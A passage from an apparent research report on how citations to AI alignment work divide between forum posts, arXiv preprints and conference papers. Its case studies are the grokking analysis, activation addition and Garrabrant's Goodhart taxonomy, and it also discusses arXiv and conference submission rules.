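Gao, Wu and Zhu (2020) studied the problems of combining the citations of arXiv preprints with those of the corresponding journal articles. Like Donner's study, theirs covers preprints and their published versions, the kind of pair whose authors, titles and identifiers are most likely to match. A similar study of forum posts would first have to identify which posts and papers are versions of the same work.

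### Raising an h-index by undoing merges

Google Scholar lets authors merge records and undo merges. To undo a merge, an author clicks on the merged article and ticks the versions to separate. Splitting one record into two can change an h-index by at most one, but an author can split several records, or split one record into many.

Van Bevern and colleagues estimated how much researchers could raise their h-index, using Google Scholar data collected on 34 AI researchers between November 2014 and January 2015. Twenty-two were early-career authors from IJCAI, a large AI conference, and twelve came from the 2011 and 2013 editions of a magazine's list of promising young AI researchers. The team first merged articles with similar titles automatically, to imitate an honest profile, and then calculated the largest h-index each person could reach by undoing merges.

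| Group | Researchers who could gain | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 list | 5 of 5 | 4 points |
| 2013 list | 4 of 7 | 1 point |
| IJCAI authors | 7 of 22 | 2 points |

Most of the early-career researchers could gain nothing, and those who could gain usually needed to undo at most two merges. The researchers from the 2011 list had far more articles and citations, so they had more merged versions that could each reach the threshold. One IJCAI author could gain five points, largely because one merged record contained many articles cited often enough to count individually.

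These figures probably overstate what an author could gain by separating true versions. The program treated two articles as versions of one work if their titles shared at least 40% of their distinct words. The two titles of *Risks from Learned Optimization* would narrowly qualify, with four of nine distinct words in common, but so would many pairs of different papers on the same subject. Separating those papers would correct a mistaken merge. Van Bevern and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on real merged profiles.

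Such manipulation is hard to prove. Merging unrelated papers leaves a record with mismatched titles, but an author who leaves versions separate can say they were too busy to tidy their profile. Forum authors are probably not very tempted to do this, because they can't separate a post from its paper if Google Scholar has no record of the post.

### Forum posts in Google Scholar

Google Scholar has records of some forum posts, and the best-documented case is the EA Forum. Slattery (2022), in *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts*, reported on 9 November that a search for "effective altruism" returned EA Forum posts, several of them apparently under the wrong titles. A commenter restricted the search to the EA Forum's web address and found about 48 links. Another user said that Alignment Forum posts had appeared in Google Scholar for some time. A third user saw results for "alignment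 forum" but none for "less wrong", though that phrase is too common for the search to prove much.

Commenters offered two explanations for how the posts got there. One, who worked in search engine optimisation, thought that Google's software had classified the pages as scholarly and guessed their titles from the source code, because the site lacked the metadata tags that academic publishers use. Another thought Google had found the posts through citations in academic papers. Both could be true, but the wrong titles fit the first explanation better. References usually give a post's correct title, so records built from them probably would too.

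If Google Scholar stores a post under the wrong title, references with the right title may fail to match it, and the post can have a record without getting credit for its citations. A LessWrong discussion about the site's review of its 2018 posts, *What are the requirements for being citable*, contains a possible example. One user reported that Google Scholar had indexed the Alignment Forum version of at least one of their posts but listed no citations for it, though there may have been none to list. The user therefore thought Google Scholar had probably picked the post up because of its formatting, not because someone had cited it.

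Nobody appears to have published a newer count, or any comparable count for LessWrong. In the later discussion that Yalvacer started, users still described Google Scholar indexing as something LessWrong could add, and one estimated that the site had around 100,000 posts. The EA Forum's 48 links are therefore a single count from a related site, now four years old. That count covers search results, so it doesn't measure how often papers cite forum posts or how many of those citations are assigned to the right record.

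## Turning a forum post into a paper

Neel Nanda's analysis of "grokking" went from forum post to preprint to conference paper, and arXiv refused it twice along the way.

### The grokking analysis

Grokking is a delayed jump in a neural network's ability. Researchers at OpenAI noticed that small networks learning arithmetic first memorised their training examples and failed on all others. After much more training on the same examples, they suddenly began to answer new ones correctly.

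In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) explained how one such network does this. They published the post on the Alignment Forum on 15 August 2022, with a notebook of code and technical details. Nanda did most of the research independently, after leaving the AI company Anthropic.

The network's task was to add two numbers x and y modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing x + y by 113. Its training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda studied the network's weights and found that it had learned a method based on waves. For a frequency w, which is a multiple of 2π/113, the method works as follows:

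1. The network converts x and y into cos(wx), sin(wx), cos(wy) and sin(wy).
2. It multiplies these values and combines the products to get cos(w(x + y)) and sin(w(x + y)).
3. For every possible answer z, it computes cos(w(x + y − z)).

The last cosine reaches its maximum when z is the correct remainder. At a single frequency, some wrong answers come very close to that maximum, so the network adds the results for five frequencies, which makes the right answer stand out clearly.

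Nanda also found that the network learned this method gradually, over thousands of training steps before its performance on new examples jumped. Networks learn some tasks abruptly even with unlimited data. In the post, Nanda argued that grokking appears when such a task is combined with limited data and a penalty on large weights, and he produced grokking in three other small tasks this way.

### Two refusals and an acceptance

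Nanda described his dealings with arXiv in the comments on a LessWrong post where Jan Brauner, an AI researcher, urged forum authors to put more of their work on arXiv. Nanda first printed the grokking post "very crudely" to a PDF and submitted that. arXiv's moderators replied that arXiv does not accept this type of content, which they labeled "Blog post". Nanda also paid someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the typesetting system most machine learning researchers use. arXiv refused the LaTeX version too, without giving a reason, and he gave up for the time being.

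Commenters blamed the first refusal on formatting, and one reported that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, apparently thought well of the content. The second refusal weakens the formatting explanation, though a post typeset in LaTeX can still read like a blog.

In January 2023, Nanda, Lawrence Chan, Tom Lieberum, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt posted a substantially rewritten version to arXiv as *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. ICLR accepted it as a spotlight paper the same year.

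| | Forum post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* | *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* |
| Date | August 2022 | January 2023 (arXiv), 2023 (ICLR) |
| Authors | Two | Five |
| Leading claim | Grokking comes from abrupt learning, limited data and a penalty on large weights | Hidden measures show steady progress before the jump |
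| Stages of training | Five, partly overlapping | Three |
| Networks | One analysed in depth | The same one, with checks on others |

The new authors added experiments as well as prose. Chan tested how far the findings held for networks with other random starting points, designs, prime moduli and penalties, and created another measure of progress. Smith ran further experiments with different starting points and settings. Nanda and Lieberum's post had listed several of these checks as ideas for future research. Steinhardt edited the text and suggested presenting the results as "progress measures", quantities that change smoothly while the network's visible performance stays flat.

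Some changes were mainly in presentation. The post's "trig loss" measures how well the network performs when it can use only the waves that belong to the general method. The paper calls essentially the same measure "restricted loss". Some of the post's speculation moved to an appendix.

The two texts are versions of one work. At the top of the post, Nanda and Lieberum now describe the paper as a "significantly updated version of this work", and in both texts the authors present the same reverse-engineered method as their own discovery. Software would have difficulty matching the two. Their titles share three of ten distinct words (30%), below the 40% that van Bevern and colleagues required for a match. Two of the paper's five authors (40%) wrote the post, while Bloch and colleagues' tool requires an author overlap of more than 70%.

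This case shows that arXiv can refuse a result in one form and accept it in another. It is impossible to tell what changed the moderators' minds, because the format, prose, experiments and author list all changed before arXiv accepted the work.

Nanda later reviewed the effort in a comment on the forum post. The paper had more than 100 citations in less than a year, although he called a decent share of them "semi-fake" because they served only to show that the field existed. He guessed that publishing in academic venues produced less than half of the work's benefit to the field, and thought the attention on Twitter had mattered much more. He also said that peer review had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better, largely thanks to Chan, who did almost all the work of meeting academic conventions. This is one author's estimate, and few forum authors have a co-author willing to do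 that work.

### Which version later papers cite

Ten later papers show how the work's citations divide between the post and the paper. They come from full-text arXiv searches for the post's title, the paper's title and the topic, plus a search for one paper by name. This is a small convenience sample, so it can't give reliable percentages.

Three of the ten study how networks learn arithmetic or related operations: Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) and *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024). Another three are about grokking itself: *Omnigrok* (2022), the paper found by name, *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) and *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026). *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) review research on how neural networks work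 internally. The remaining two are *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), on how networks store more features than they have neurons, and *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024).

| Citing paper | First posted | Version cited |
|---|---|---|
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | September 2022 | Forum post |
| *Omnigrok* | October 2022 | arXiv preprint, in a March 2023 revision |
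| *A Toy Model of Universality* | February 2023 | Paper, dated January 2023 with no venue |
| *The Clock and the Pizza* | June 2023 | ICLR paper |
| *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* | February 2024 | ICLR paper |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* | April 2024 | ICLR paper |
| *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* | May 2024 | arXiv preprint |
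| *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* | December 2024 | arXiv preprint |
| *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* | September 2026 | Paper, venue undetermined |
| *Understanding AI from the Inside* | November 2026 | Paper, venue undetermined |

Of the ten papers, *Toy Models of Superposition* cites the post, three cite the preprint and three cite the ICLR version. The other three cite the paper, but it is unclear which version. An index that merged the preprint and the ICLR paper could collect nine of the ten citations under one record. An index that kept them apart would divide those nine between two records. Either index would miss the citation in *Toy Models of Superposition* unless it also had a record of the post.

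The only paper that cites the post came out before the preprint existed. Its reference gives the authors, title, year and a link, but doesn't name the Alignment Forum, so software that ignored the link would have little to match.

*Omnigrok* probably contains a displaced citation. Its first version appeared three months before the preprint, so if that version cited the work at all, it must have cited the post or the notebook. The revised version cites the preprint and credits the work with suggesting that grokking is a phase change caused by limited data and regularisation (here, the penalty on large weights). This is the post's main claim, but the paper's abstract doesn't mention limited data. The reference also misspells Lieberum's name as "Liberum", and small errors like this can produce stray citations.

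Some authors who are willing to cite forum posts still choose the paper once there is one, so reluctance to cite websites doesn't explain their choice. The same revision of *Omnigrok* cites an issue of the *Alignment Newsletter* at its Alignment Forum address. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* cites at least four Alignment Forum posts, but cites the ICLR version of the grokking work.

The forum post also points readers to the paper and now includes a reference to the arXiv preprint under "Citation Info". Someone who copies the reference from ML Anthology, an online collection of machine learning papers, gets the ICLR version by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) instead, so even careful readers can cite different versions.

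Habit probably also affects which version gets cited. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* gives arXiv as the source for many papers, including one that *The Clock and the Pizza* lists under ICLR. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* mixes the two versions in a single reference, giving ICLR as the venue but the preprint's month, January 2023, as the date.

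The grokking paper doesn't cite the forum post it grew out of, so it adds nothing to the post's citation count. It does cite blog posts by Beren Millidge and Jacob Steinhardt, and Steinhardt is one of the paper's coauthors.

### Brauner's case for arXiv

Brauner argued in an August 2022 post that many forum posts could easily be on arXiv and would benefit considerably. They would appear in Google Scholar searches, and arXiv's newsletters and recommendation tools would bring extra readers. They could also collect visible citations, which would attract more readers and then more citations. Brauner thought a preprint would establish more firmly who had made a contribution and give machine learning authors something more credible to cite than a forum post.

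Brauner wrote that conference publication would increase readership and citations further but require significantly more work. Submitting a post to arXiv might take less than an hour if all went well. Brauner thought most LessWrong posts didn't belong on arXiv, but recommended it for research contributions, especially those with an audience beyond LessWrong, and gave the grokking post as an example.

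One commenter supported the argument from experience as a research consultant outside AI. When summarizing evidence for governments and companies, this person had almost always excluded anything that Google Scholar or a publication database didn't index. Another commenter doubted that arXiv offered much besides status, since a web search for an AI safety topic would bring up LessWrong and the Alignment Forum anyway, and a web page is easier to read than a PDF. The two commenters had different readers in mind. A preprint mainly helps people who search only academic databases and may never find the post, rather than those who already search the open web for alignment research.

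Others wanted to reduce the work for authors. A LessWrong developer had nearly finished a feature for exporting posts as academic-looking PDFs and offered to complete it. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, warned that automatic export probably wouldn't satisfy arXiv, because moderators expect papers to look like those at standard conferences. He also advised against submitting anything whose content took less than about 300 hours to create, and worried that many weak papers would annoy the moderators.

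### How much work conversion takes

The best figures in the thread come from David Manheim, who had helped turn several forum posts into arXiv papers, including Issa Rice's post about why people work on the theoretical foundations of AI agents. Rice estimated that writing the post had taken less than 20 hours, not counting reading and thinking done for a larger project. Rice then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. Manheim thought he had added another 20 to 60 hours, and was surprised that the total came to about 110 to 150. The conversion therefore took more than five times as long as writing the post.

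Much of that time improved the work. Manheim considered the extra text, figures and citations valuable, but not the change to a more scholarly style or the struggles with LaTeX margins and diagrams. For another paper, on how measures fail once people make them targets, he estimated that the authors and their helpers had spent about 100 hours on extensions, diagrams and polishing. A third paper summarised a series of posts from a project that had taken at least 1,000 hours. Converting the posts took only a couple of thousand dollars and probably a few dozen hours of editing, partly because the team skipped LaTeX and used screenshots for the diagrams.

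Only the 89-hour figure was logged, and all three papers involved Manheim, so these numbers don't establish how long the work typically takes. They also don't contradict Brauner's estimate of less than an hour, which was for submitting a post that already resembled a paper. David Holmes, a commenter with 28 papers on arXiv, said that submission usually took him less than 15 minutes. Most of the time goes into writing a paper that is ready to submit.

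arXiv does not enforce a 300-hour minimum either. Rice's post and its conversion took less than 170 hours together, excluding the earlier reading, and arXiv accepted the paper. arXiv twice refused the grokking post, which now has a karma score of 106 on the Alignment Forum, although Manheim expected that moderators would probably not object to any alignment post with more than about 25 upvotes there or 100 on LessWrong.

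Professional help doesn't guarantee acceptance either. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, hired someone to convert *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, his book-length series of posts, into a PDF. arXiv rejected it without giving a reason. Byrnes was reluctant to speculate but suggested possible reasons, including the single-column layout, the casual tone with funny pictures, and the unusual mixture of subjects. He put the series on OSF, a free repository for research in any field, and was content with that.

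### arXiv's current rules

arXiv's general moderation policy doesn't ban research because it first appeared on a blog. Its requirements are about the form and content of what the author submits. A paper must be self-contained, with properly prepared sections, figures and references and a fairly neutral tone. Moderators may decline research proposals, course projects and anything else without original or substantive research. They may also turn down work that needs significant revision, and they don't give feedback.

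A careless first submission can affect later ones, because under arXiv's policy moderators will look more closely at future submissions from anyone whose work arXiv has previously declined or delayed. Authors can appeal, contrary to what one commenter on Brauner's post believed, but arXiv may require acceptance by a conventional journal before it considers the appeal.

In 2025 arXiv tightened its rules for computer science after receiving a large number of AI-generated review articles. Review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will accept them. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted either type, but moderators had let some through at their discretion. The change doesn't affect ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology.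 arXiv may extend the rule to other fields if they get a similar influx of AI-generated papers.

Besides the October 2026 limit of two new papers a month, authors may have no more than three submissions in progress at once, and they can replace a paper only once a week after its fifth version.

These rules affect some kinds of forum post much more than others:

| Kind of post | Main obstacle on arXiv |
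|---|---|
| New experiments or proofs | The author must rewrite it as a research article |
| Argument for a position | In computer science, it needs peer review first |
| Survey of existing research | In computer science, it needs peer review first |
| Research agenda | Moderators may decline it as a proposal |
| Series of posts | Tone and format, and the monthly limit if the author submits the parts separately |

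The 2025 peer review rule is probably the most important for alignment, because in Kirchner and colleagues' collection, theoretical topics were more common on the Alignment Forum than on arXiv. Many conceptual posts contain original analysis and also argue for a view, so a moderator could reasonably classify them as either research or position papers. In 2022 Hendrycks recommended arXiv's Computers and Society section for conceptual and philosophical pieces, but that section is part of computer science, so the rule applies there.

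The rule also stops authors from putting a position paper on arXiv while they wait for referees, so the forum post may remain the only public version for many months. Anyone who builds on the argument in that time has to cite the post, and the citation may go uncounted.

Under the monthly limit, submitting a ten-part series as ten papers would take five months, although arXiv may ask authors to combine similar submissions anyway. The limit is a bigger obstacle to the central service that Brauner's commenters wanted, which would convert and submit posts for their authors, because a single account can now submit only 24 papers a year.

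### Conference rules on earlier posts

A conference could object to an earlier forum post because it considers the result already published, or because it thinks a public post with the authors' names on it defeats anonymous review.

An earlier forum post doesn't normally break the prior publication or anonymity rules at ICLR or NeurIPS. ICLR prohibits papers that substantially repeat work already published or under review elsewhere, but its guidelines have exempted work that appeared on websites without peer review, such as arXiv. A forum post fits that description. In its 2024 call for papers, NeurIPS said it would not reject a submission because a preprint with the authors' names on it existed on arXiv, a personal website or social media, and it told reviewers not to look for such preprints. These rules don't mention LessWrong or the Alignment Forum by name, and conferences revise their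 guidelines every year, so authors should check the current wording.

ICLR accepted the grokking paper although two of its authors had published the main result under their own names months earlier, in a post that many interpretability researchers had probably seen.

The submitted manuscript still has to be anonymous. An author who writes "in our earlier post" and links to it reveals who they are. Authors can instead cite the post as if someone else had written it, or leave it out. In 2024, NeurIPS explicitly allowed authors to omit their own preprint of the same work. If they leave the post out and forget to add the reference after acceptance, the published paper will not mention the earlier version.

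## How citations divided in two documented cases

The grokking paper had the same title on arXiv and at ICLR. The preprint on activation addition, a method for steering language models, got a new title and author list about 14 months after it was first posted, and other people now date it to either 2023 or 2024. By contrast, the paper that grew out of Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law has kept one title since March 2018.

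### How activation addition works

The output of each layer in a language model is a long list of numbers called activations. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, steer a model by changing these numbers while it runs. To make the output more loving, they run the model once on the word "Love" and once on the word "Hate", record the activations at one layer, and subtract the second set from the first. They then add a multiple of the difference to the activations for the user's prompt at the same layer:

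steered activations = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h comes from the user's prompt, h₊ from "Love" and h₋ from "Hate", and c sets the strength. In one example, the unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The method needs only a pair of contrasting prompts and no training.

### From forum post to ICLR submission

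Alexander Turner and several collaborators first published the method in May 2023, in a forum post called *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*. They had originally called the method "algebraic value editing". A commenter objected that it was pretentious to talk about editing a model's values, and one of the authors replied that he had phased the name out for that reason. The code repository still used the old name, so some early references may have too.

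Readers treated the post as a paper almost at once. One asked whether the team planned to put it on arXiv. Another said a reading group at DeepMind had just discussed "this paper" and that people there were confused about why it wasn't on arXiv. An author answered that an arXiv version was coming and that the team was working with Gavin Leech, who had not been part of the original project, to turn the results into a conference paper.

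The preprint, *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, followed in August 2023 with six authors. Leech wrote the main text from the post. His web page for the paper lists 190 hours of work, apparently his alone. This is more than twice the 89 hours Issa Rice logged when converting a post, though Leech's figure may include later revisions.

The preprint added systematic tests to the post's sample outputs. One test used 300,000 web documents, half of which contained words about weddings. Adding a "weddings" vector made GPT-2-XL better at predicting the sentences about weddings. In another test, steering at the best layer made the model write about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without steering. The main result was the same as the post's, so the preprint is a version of the same work.

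The team then announced the preprint in a second LessWrong post, *ActAdd: Steering Language Models without Optimization*. It summarised the new tests in enough detail that someone could cite the post for them.

In October 2024 the authors replaced the arXiv text with a revision called *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. "Activation engineering" is their name for all methods that change a model's activations, including activation addition. Juan Vazquez joined as a seventh author after running experiments on newer models. Leech and David Udell swapped places, making Leech third and Udell fourth. In the new abstract, they said that activation addition achieved the best results so far at making text less toxic and turning negative text positive.

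The team also prepared a text for ICLR 2025, under the October title *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, that withdrew this claim. In that text, activation addition reduced toxicity by 20% on one standard test and 6% on another, compared with 29% and 37% for the best competing methods. The team explained that stronger methods had come out since its first comparisons and that activation addition did not reliably perform best on standardised tests. Anyone who cites the work for its performance therefore needs to say which text they mean, because the arXiv and ICLR abstracts contradict each other.

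ICLR probably did not accept the paper, though the evidence is indirect. Leech's page links to the submission on OpenReview, the website where ICLR conducts its reviews, but still lists the work as a preprint. This is weak evidence on its own, because the entry still has the 2023 title and so may be outdated. However, a review of steering methods published in September 2025, months after the conference, cites the work as "Turner et al., 2024", and an accepted paper would normally be dated 2025. The team had apparently also submitted the paper to ICML, another large machine learning conference, since the October 2024 revision thanks an anonymous ICML reviewer.

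| Date | Text | Title | New material |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Forum post | *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* | The method, with sample outputs |
| August 2023 | arXiv preprint | *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization* | Systematic tests on GPT-2-XL |
| 2023, after the preprint | Second forum post | *ActAdd: Steering Language Models without Optimization* | None, a summary of the preprint |
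| October 2024 | Revised preprint | *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* | Toxicity and sentiment tests, a seventh author |
| For ICLR 2025 | Conference submission | *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* | Tests on a newer model, weaker claims |

The August 2023 and October 2024 texts share one arXiv number, so they are two revisions of a single version. Citations normally split between versions, but an index could also split the citations to this preprint if it creates a separate record for each title.

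### How one preprint acquired two years

arXiv shows two dates for a revised paper, the date of first submission and the date of the latest revision. A person or a program that copies a reference has to choose one of them. In one reader's public notes on Turner and colleagues' paper, the reference gives 10 October 2024, the date of the revision. The notes also give the paper the key "turner2024", a label that reference software uses to find an entry. The arXiv number in the same reference begins with 2308, which stands for August 2023.

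People can cite the same preprint in good faith as either "Turner et al. 2023" or "Turner et al. 2024". A copy downloaded in its first year would have the earlier date and the old title, while one downloaded in 2025 would probably have the later date and the new title, because arXiv shows the latest revision by default.

The later date makes the history of the field harder to follow. The September 2025 review cites "Turner et al., 2024" and a 2023 paper by Kenneth Li and colleagues together as initial work on steering. Turner's team published activation addition in May 2023, but a reader going by the citation dates would place it a year after Li's work. Turner's team describes Li's similar method as independent of theirs. They also say that representation engineering, a related approach that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, followed their work, although the 2024 date makes it appear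 to have come first.

Other websites list the work just as inconsistently. ar5iv, a site that converts arXiv papers into web pages, still shows the 2023 title and the six original authors. The heading on Leech's page matches no arXiv title because it omits "Activation Addition" and uses British spelling. MATS, a research training programme for people entering AI alignment, uses the title of the first forum post on its mentor page for Alex Turner, but its page for the paper uses the 2024 title and names all seven authors.

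| Listing | Title | Year | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, page on Turner | *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* | Not given | Not given |
| ar5iv | *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization* | Not given | Six |
| Leech's page, heading | *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* | 2023 | Six |
| Leech's page, full text | *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* | ICLR 2025 | Seven |
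| MATS, page on the paper | *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* | Not given | Seven |
| One reader's notes | *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* | 2024 | Seven |

These six listings are a hand-picked sample of web pages, not of reference lists. They show which titles, dates and author lists are in circulation, but not how often researchers use each one in papers. They also don't give a citation total, and the citations field on MATS's page for the paper is blank.

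### What the new title does to matching

An index can use the arXiv number to match references despite the change of title. The change can cause problems when a reference has no number or the software doesn't use it. The 2023 title has 66 characters and the 2024 title has 52, so turning one into the other takes at least 14 edits. That is a difference of at least 0.21, more than four times the limit in Bloch and colleagues' tool. The author lists would easily pass the same tool's test, since six of the seven names match.

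The looser test that van Bevern and colleagues used, which requires two titles to share 40% of their distinct words, gives a more surprising result:

| Titles compared | Distinct words in common | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First post and 2023 preprint | 2 of 12 | 17% |
| First post and 2024 revision | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Second post and 2023 preprint | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Second post and 2024 revision | 3 of 9 | 33% |
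| 2023 preprint and 2024 revision | 4 of 9 | 44% |

Under this test, the two preprint titles narrowly count as the same work. So do the preprint's original title and the title of the second post, which announced the preprint. The title of the first post, where the team first published the method, matches neither preprint title. An index that had records for both posts and relied on titles would be more likely to credit the preprint with citations to the announcement than with citations to the original research.

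The reordering of authors has a smaller effect. Reference styles that print three names before "et al." give "Turner, Thiergart, Udell" for the first text and "Turner, Thiergart, Leech" for the revision. This would not affect software that compares only the first author, but a person checking a bibliography for duplicates might well mistake the two entries for different papers, especially when the titles and years also differ.

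Some citations may also go to other works with similar names. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) computes a steering vector by averaging the differences over many pairs of examples instead of using a single pair. Turner is the last of its six authors, and it appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. It is a successor work because its method and results are new, but an author who wants a peer-reviewed source for activation addition could easily cite it instead.

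MATS's page on Turner also credits an earlier project, on a network that solves mazes, with introducing "steering vectors", but Turner and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Nishant Subramani and colleagues for that term. Someone citing the general idea of a steering vector could therefore reasonably choose any of several works. This can lower the citation count for activation addition as citation splitting does, although it is a different problem.

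### Garrabrant's Goodhart taxonomy

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop working once people use it to control something. If a school earns money for high test scores, for example, its teachers may coach pupils for the test and neglect everything else. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a LessWrong post from December 2017, Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen:

- **Regressional:** The option with the highest measured value has usually benefited from measurement error, so its true value tends to be lower.
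- **Extremal:** The measure and the goal go together in ordinary cases but come apart in extreme ones.
- **Causal:** The measure and the goal are correlated, but the measure doesn't cause the goal, so raising the measure may not help.
- **Adversarial:** People with other aims manipulate the measure.

David Manheim had been discussing Goodhart's law with Garrabrant and pushed for a paper. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) explains the four mechanisms in more detail and applies them to economic regulation, public policy and machine learning. Manheim and Garrabrant posted the ten-page paper on arXiv on 13 March 2018, revised it on 27 March and 9 April, and last revised it on 24 February 2019.

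The two authors described the relationship between the texts differently. According to its abstract, the paper "expands on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant", which suggests a successor work. But in *New paper* (2018), an announcement on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Garrabrant wrote that Manheim had helped "write up my taxonomy as a paper".

The post and the paper are best treated as versions of one work, because both have the same four mechanisms as their main result and Garrabrant as an author. But Manheim extended the paper to cover points on which he disagreed with the post, so anyone citing those points needs to cite the paper.

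The post and the paper would be hard for an index to match. Their titles share only Goodhart's name, which is possessive in one of them. The post's only author is listed second on the paper, so a reference to the post begins with "Garrabrant" and a reference to the paper with "Manheim".

dblp lists the paper only as an arXiv item from 2018, with no conference or journal version. It also lists a 2019 journal article by Manheim alone, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. The title and the single author suggest a successor work, but a hurried reader could take it for the published form of the Goodhart paper.

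### How many citations the Goodhart paper has

In a comment on Jan Brauner's post about arXiv, Manheim reported that the Goodhart paper had received 57 citations, seven in its first year and 50 since. He probably got the figures from Google Scholar, because he added that Google had not yet found any citations to two newer papers. The count may be from 2023. Brauner published the post in August 2022, but Manheim described the two newer papers as having come out "last year", and dblp dates one of them, the summary report of a project on modelling AI risk, to 2022.

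Only 12% of the Goodhart paper's 57 citations came in the first year. In Donner's study, most preprint citations came by the end of the year after the preprint, probably because authors then switched to citing the published version. The Goodhart paper had no published version, so authors could keep citing the preprint. This one case is consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it.

CitEc, a citation index for economics, lists seven citations for the paper in its profile of David Manheim, updated on 16 May 2026. That is about an eighth of the total Manheim had reported more than two years earlier. Most papers that discuss Goodhart's law in the context of AI are outside CitEc's field. The index probably includes this paper only because Manheim and Garrabrant listed it under general finance on arXiv as well as under artificial intelligence.

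CitEc also dates the paper to 2019, although it first appeared in 2018. This is probably because the paper was revised in February 2019, just as the October 2024 revision probably gave activation addition its second year. Manheim's journal article is also from 2019, so software that relied on first author and year could confuse the two. CitEc still matched at least some citations to the right paper, probably because the title had not changed. CitEc also drops the apostrophe from "Goodhart's", but most matching software can easily handle one missing character.

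Other pages that use CitEc's data show different numbers. An older copy of the CitEc profile shows five citations. IDEAS, a free catalogue of economics research that takes its citations from CitEc, lists six works that cite Manheim and Garrabrant. Delays in updates between the sites may account for all of the difference.

Duplicate records among the citing papers could also have added to the count. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth when AI might wipe out humanity, appears on IDEAS as a working paper from a university in Vienna, but CitEc's profile lists it as an arXiv preprint. If CitEc counted both versions, the paper would account for two of the seven citations. CitEc does contain duplicates. The same profile lists Manheim's paper on vaccine guarantees twice, though neither record has any citations.

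### The works that cite the Goodhart paper

The six citing works on IDEAS make up a very small sample, and only one of them is from 2025 or later. Besides Growiec and Prettner's paper, they are:

- Oliver Braganza's 2019 paper on why scientists choose sample sizes that make results hard to reproduce
- A 2019 report on financial regulation by Prasanna Gai and colleagues for the European Systemic Risk Board
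- Manheim's own *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018)
- Jack Nunn and Thomas Shafee's 2021 proposal for a standard way to record data about research projects
- A 2024 paper by Edward Chen and colleagues on machine learning in nuclear power plants

IDEAS links all six citing works to the arXiv paper, but this doesn't show that economists prefer the paper to the post. IDEAS gets its records from publishers, and LessWrong does not appear to supply any. A citation to the post would therefore have had no record to link to, so the sample could not have included works that cited only the post.

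IDEAS can't count the link between the two versions either. It has no reference list for the Goodhart paper, so it would miss a citation from the paper to Garrabrant's post even if the post had a record.

Five of the six listed works come from people other than the paper's authors, and their subjects range from bank regulation to nuclear engineering. Most of these readers would have had little reason to visit LessWrong. They might have heard of the post in some other way, but their usual databases covered the preprint.

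### How the two cases differ

| | Activation addition | Goodhart taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Titles of the preprint | Two | One |
| Years in use for the preprint | 2023 and 2024 | 2018 and 2019 |
| Authors of the preprint | Six, later seven | Two |
| First author of the post and the preprint | Turner for the preprint, and he co-wrote the post | Garrabrant for the post, Manheim for the preprint |
| Conference or journal version | Probably none | None on dblp |
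| Highest dated count | None on the listings above | 57, in 2022 or 2023 |

Later revisions gave both preprints a second year, so a wrong date alone is probably common and fairly harmless. Software and readers can usually match two references when the title and first author stay the same. Citations of Activation addition are more likely to split because its title, year and author list all changed in a single revision. A bibliography that lists both "Turner et al. 2023" and "Turner et al. 2024" may look correct to everyone who checks it.

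For the Goodhart taxonomy, the main risk is that citations are split between the post and the preprint. The two have different titles and first authors, and the preprint's citation counts don't show how many papers cite the post. Activation addition has the same problem, and citations to its preprint may also be split.

A complete citation count for the Goodhart taxonomy requires searching for two titles, combining the lists of citing papers and removing the duplicates. For activation addition, it requires searching for at least five titles, including Leech's shortened one, and then separating the results from those for contrastive activation addition.

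## Does republication make forum work count?

In the grokking and Goodhart cases, nearly all the citations that anyone has counted went to the paper rather than the forum post. Whether this means forum research counts in machine learning only after republication depends on what "count" means. A work may count because people who measure a field include it in their totals, or because other researchers use and cite it.

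Counting as a conference paper is different from counting as work that researchers use. A tally of conference papers includes papers that nobody cites and leaves out forum posts that many researchers rely on.

The claim that republication makes forum work count depends on four premises:

1. The counts that people use in machine learning include only papers that have a record in an index or a conference's proceedings.
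2. Most forum posts have no such record.
3. Republication creates a record, and later citations go to it.
4. Those citations would not have come if the authors had left the work on the forum.

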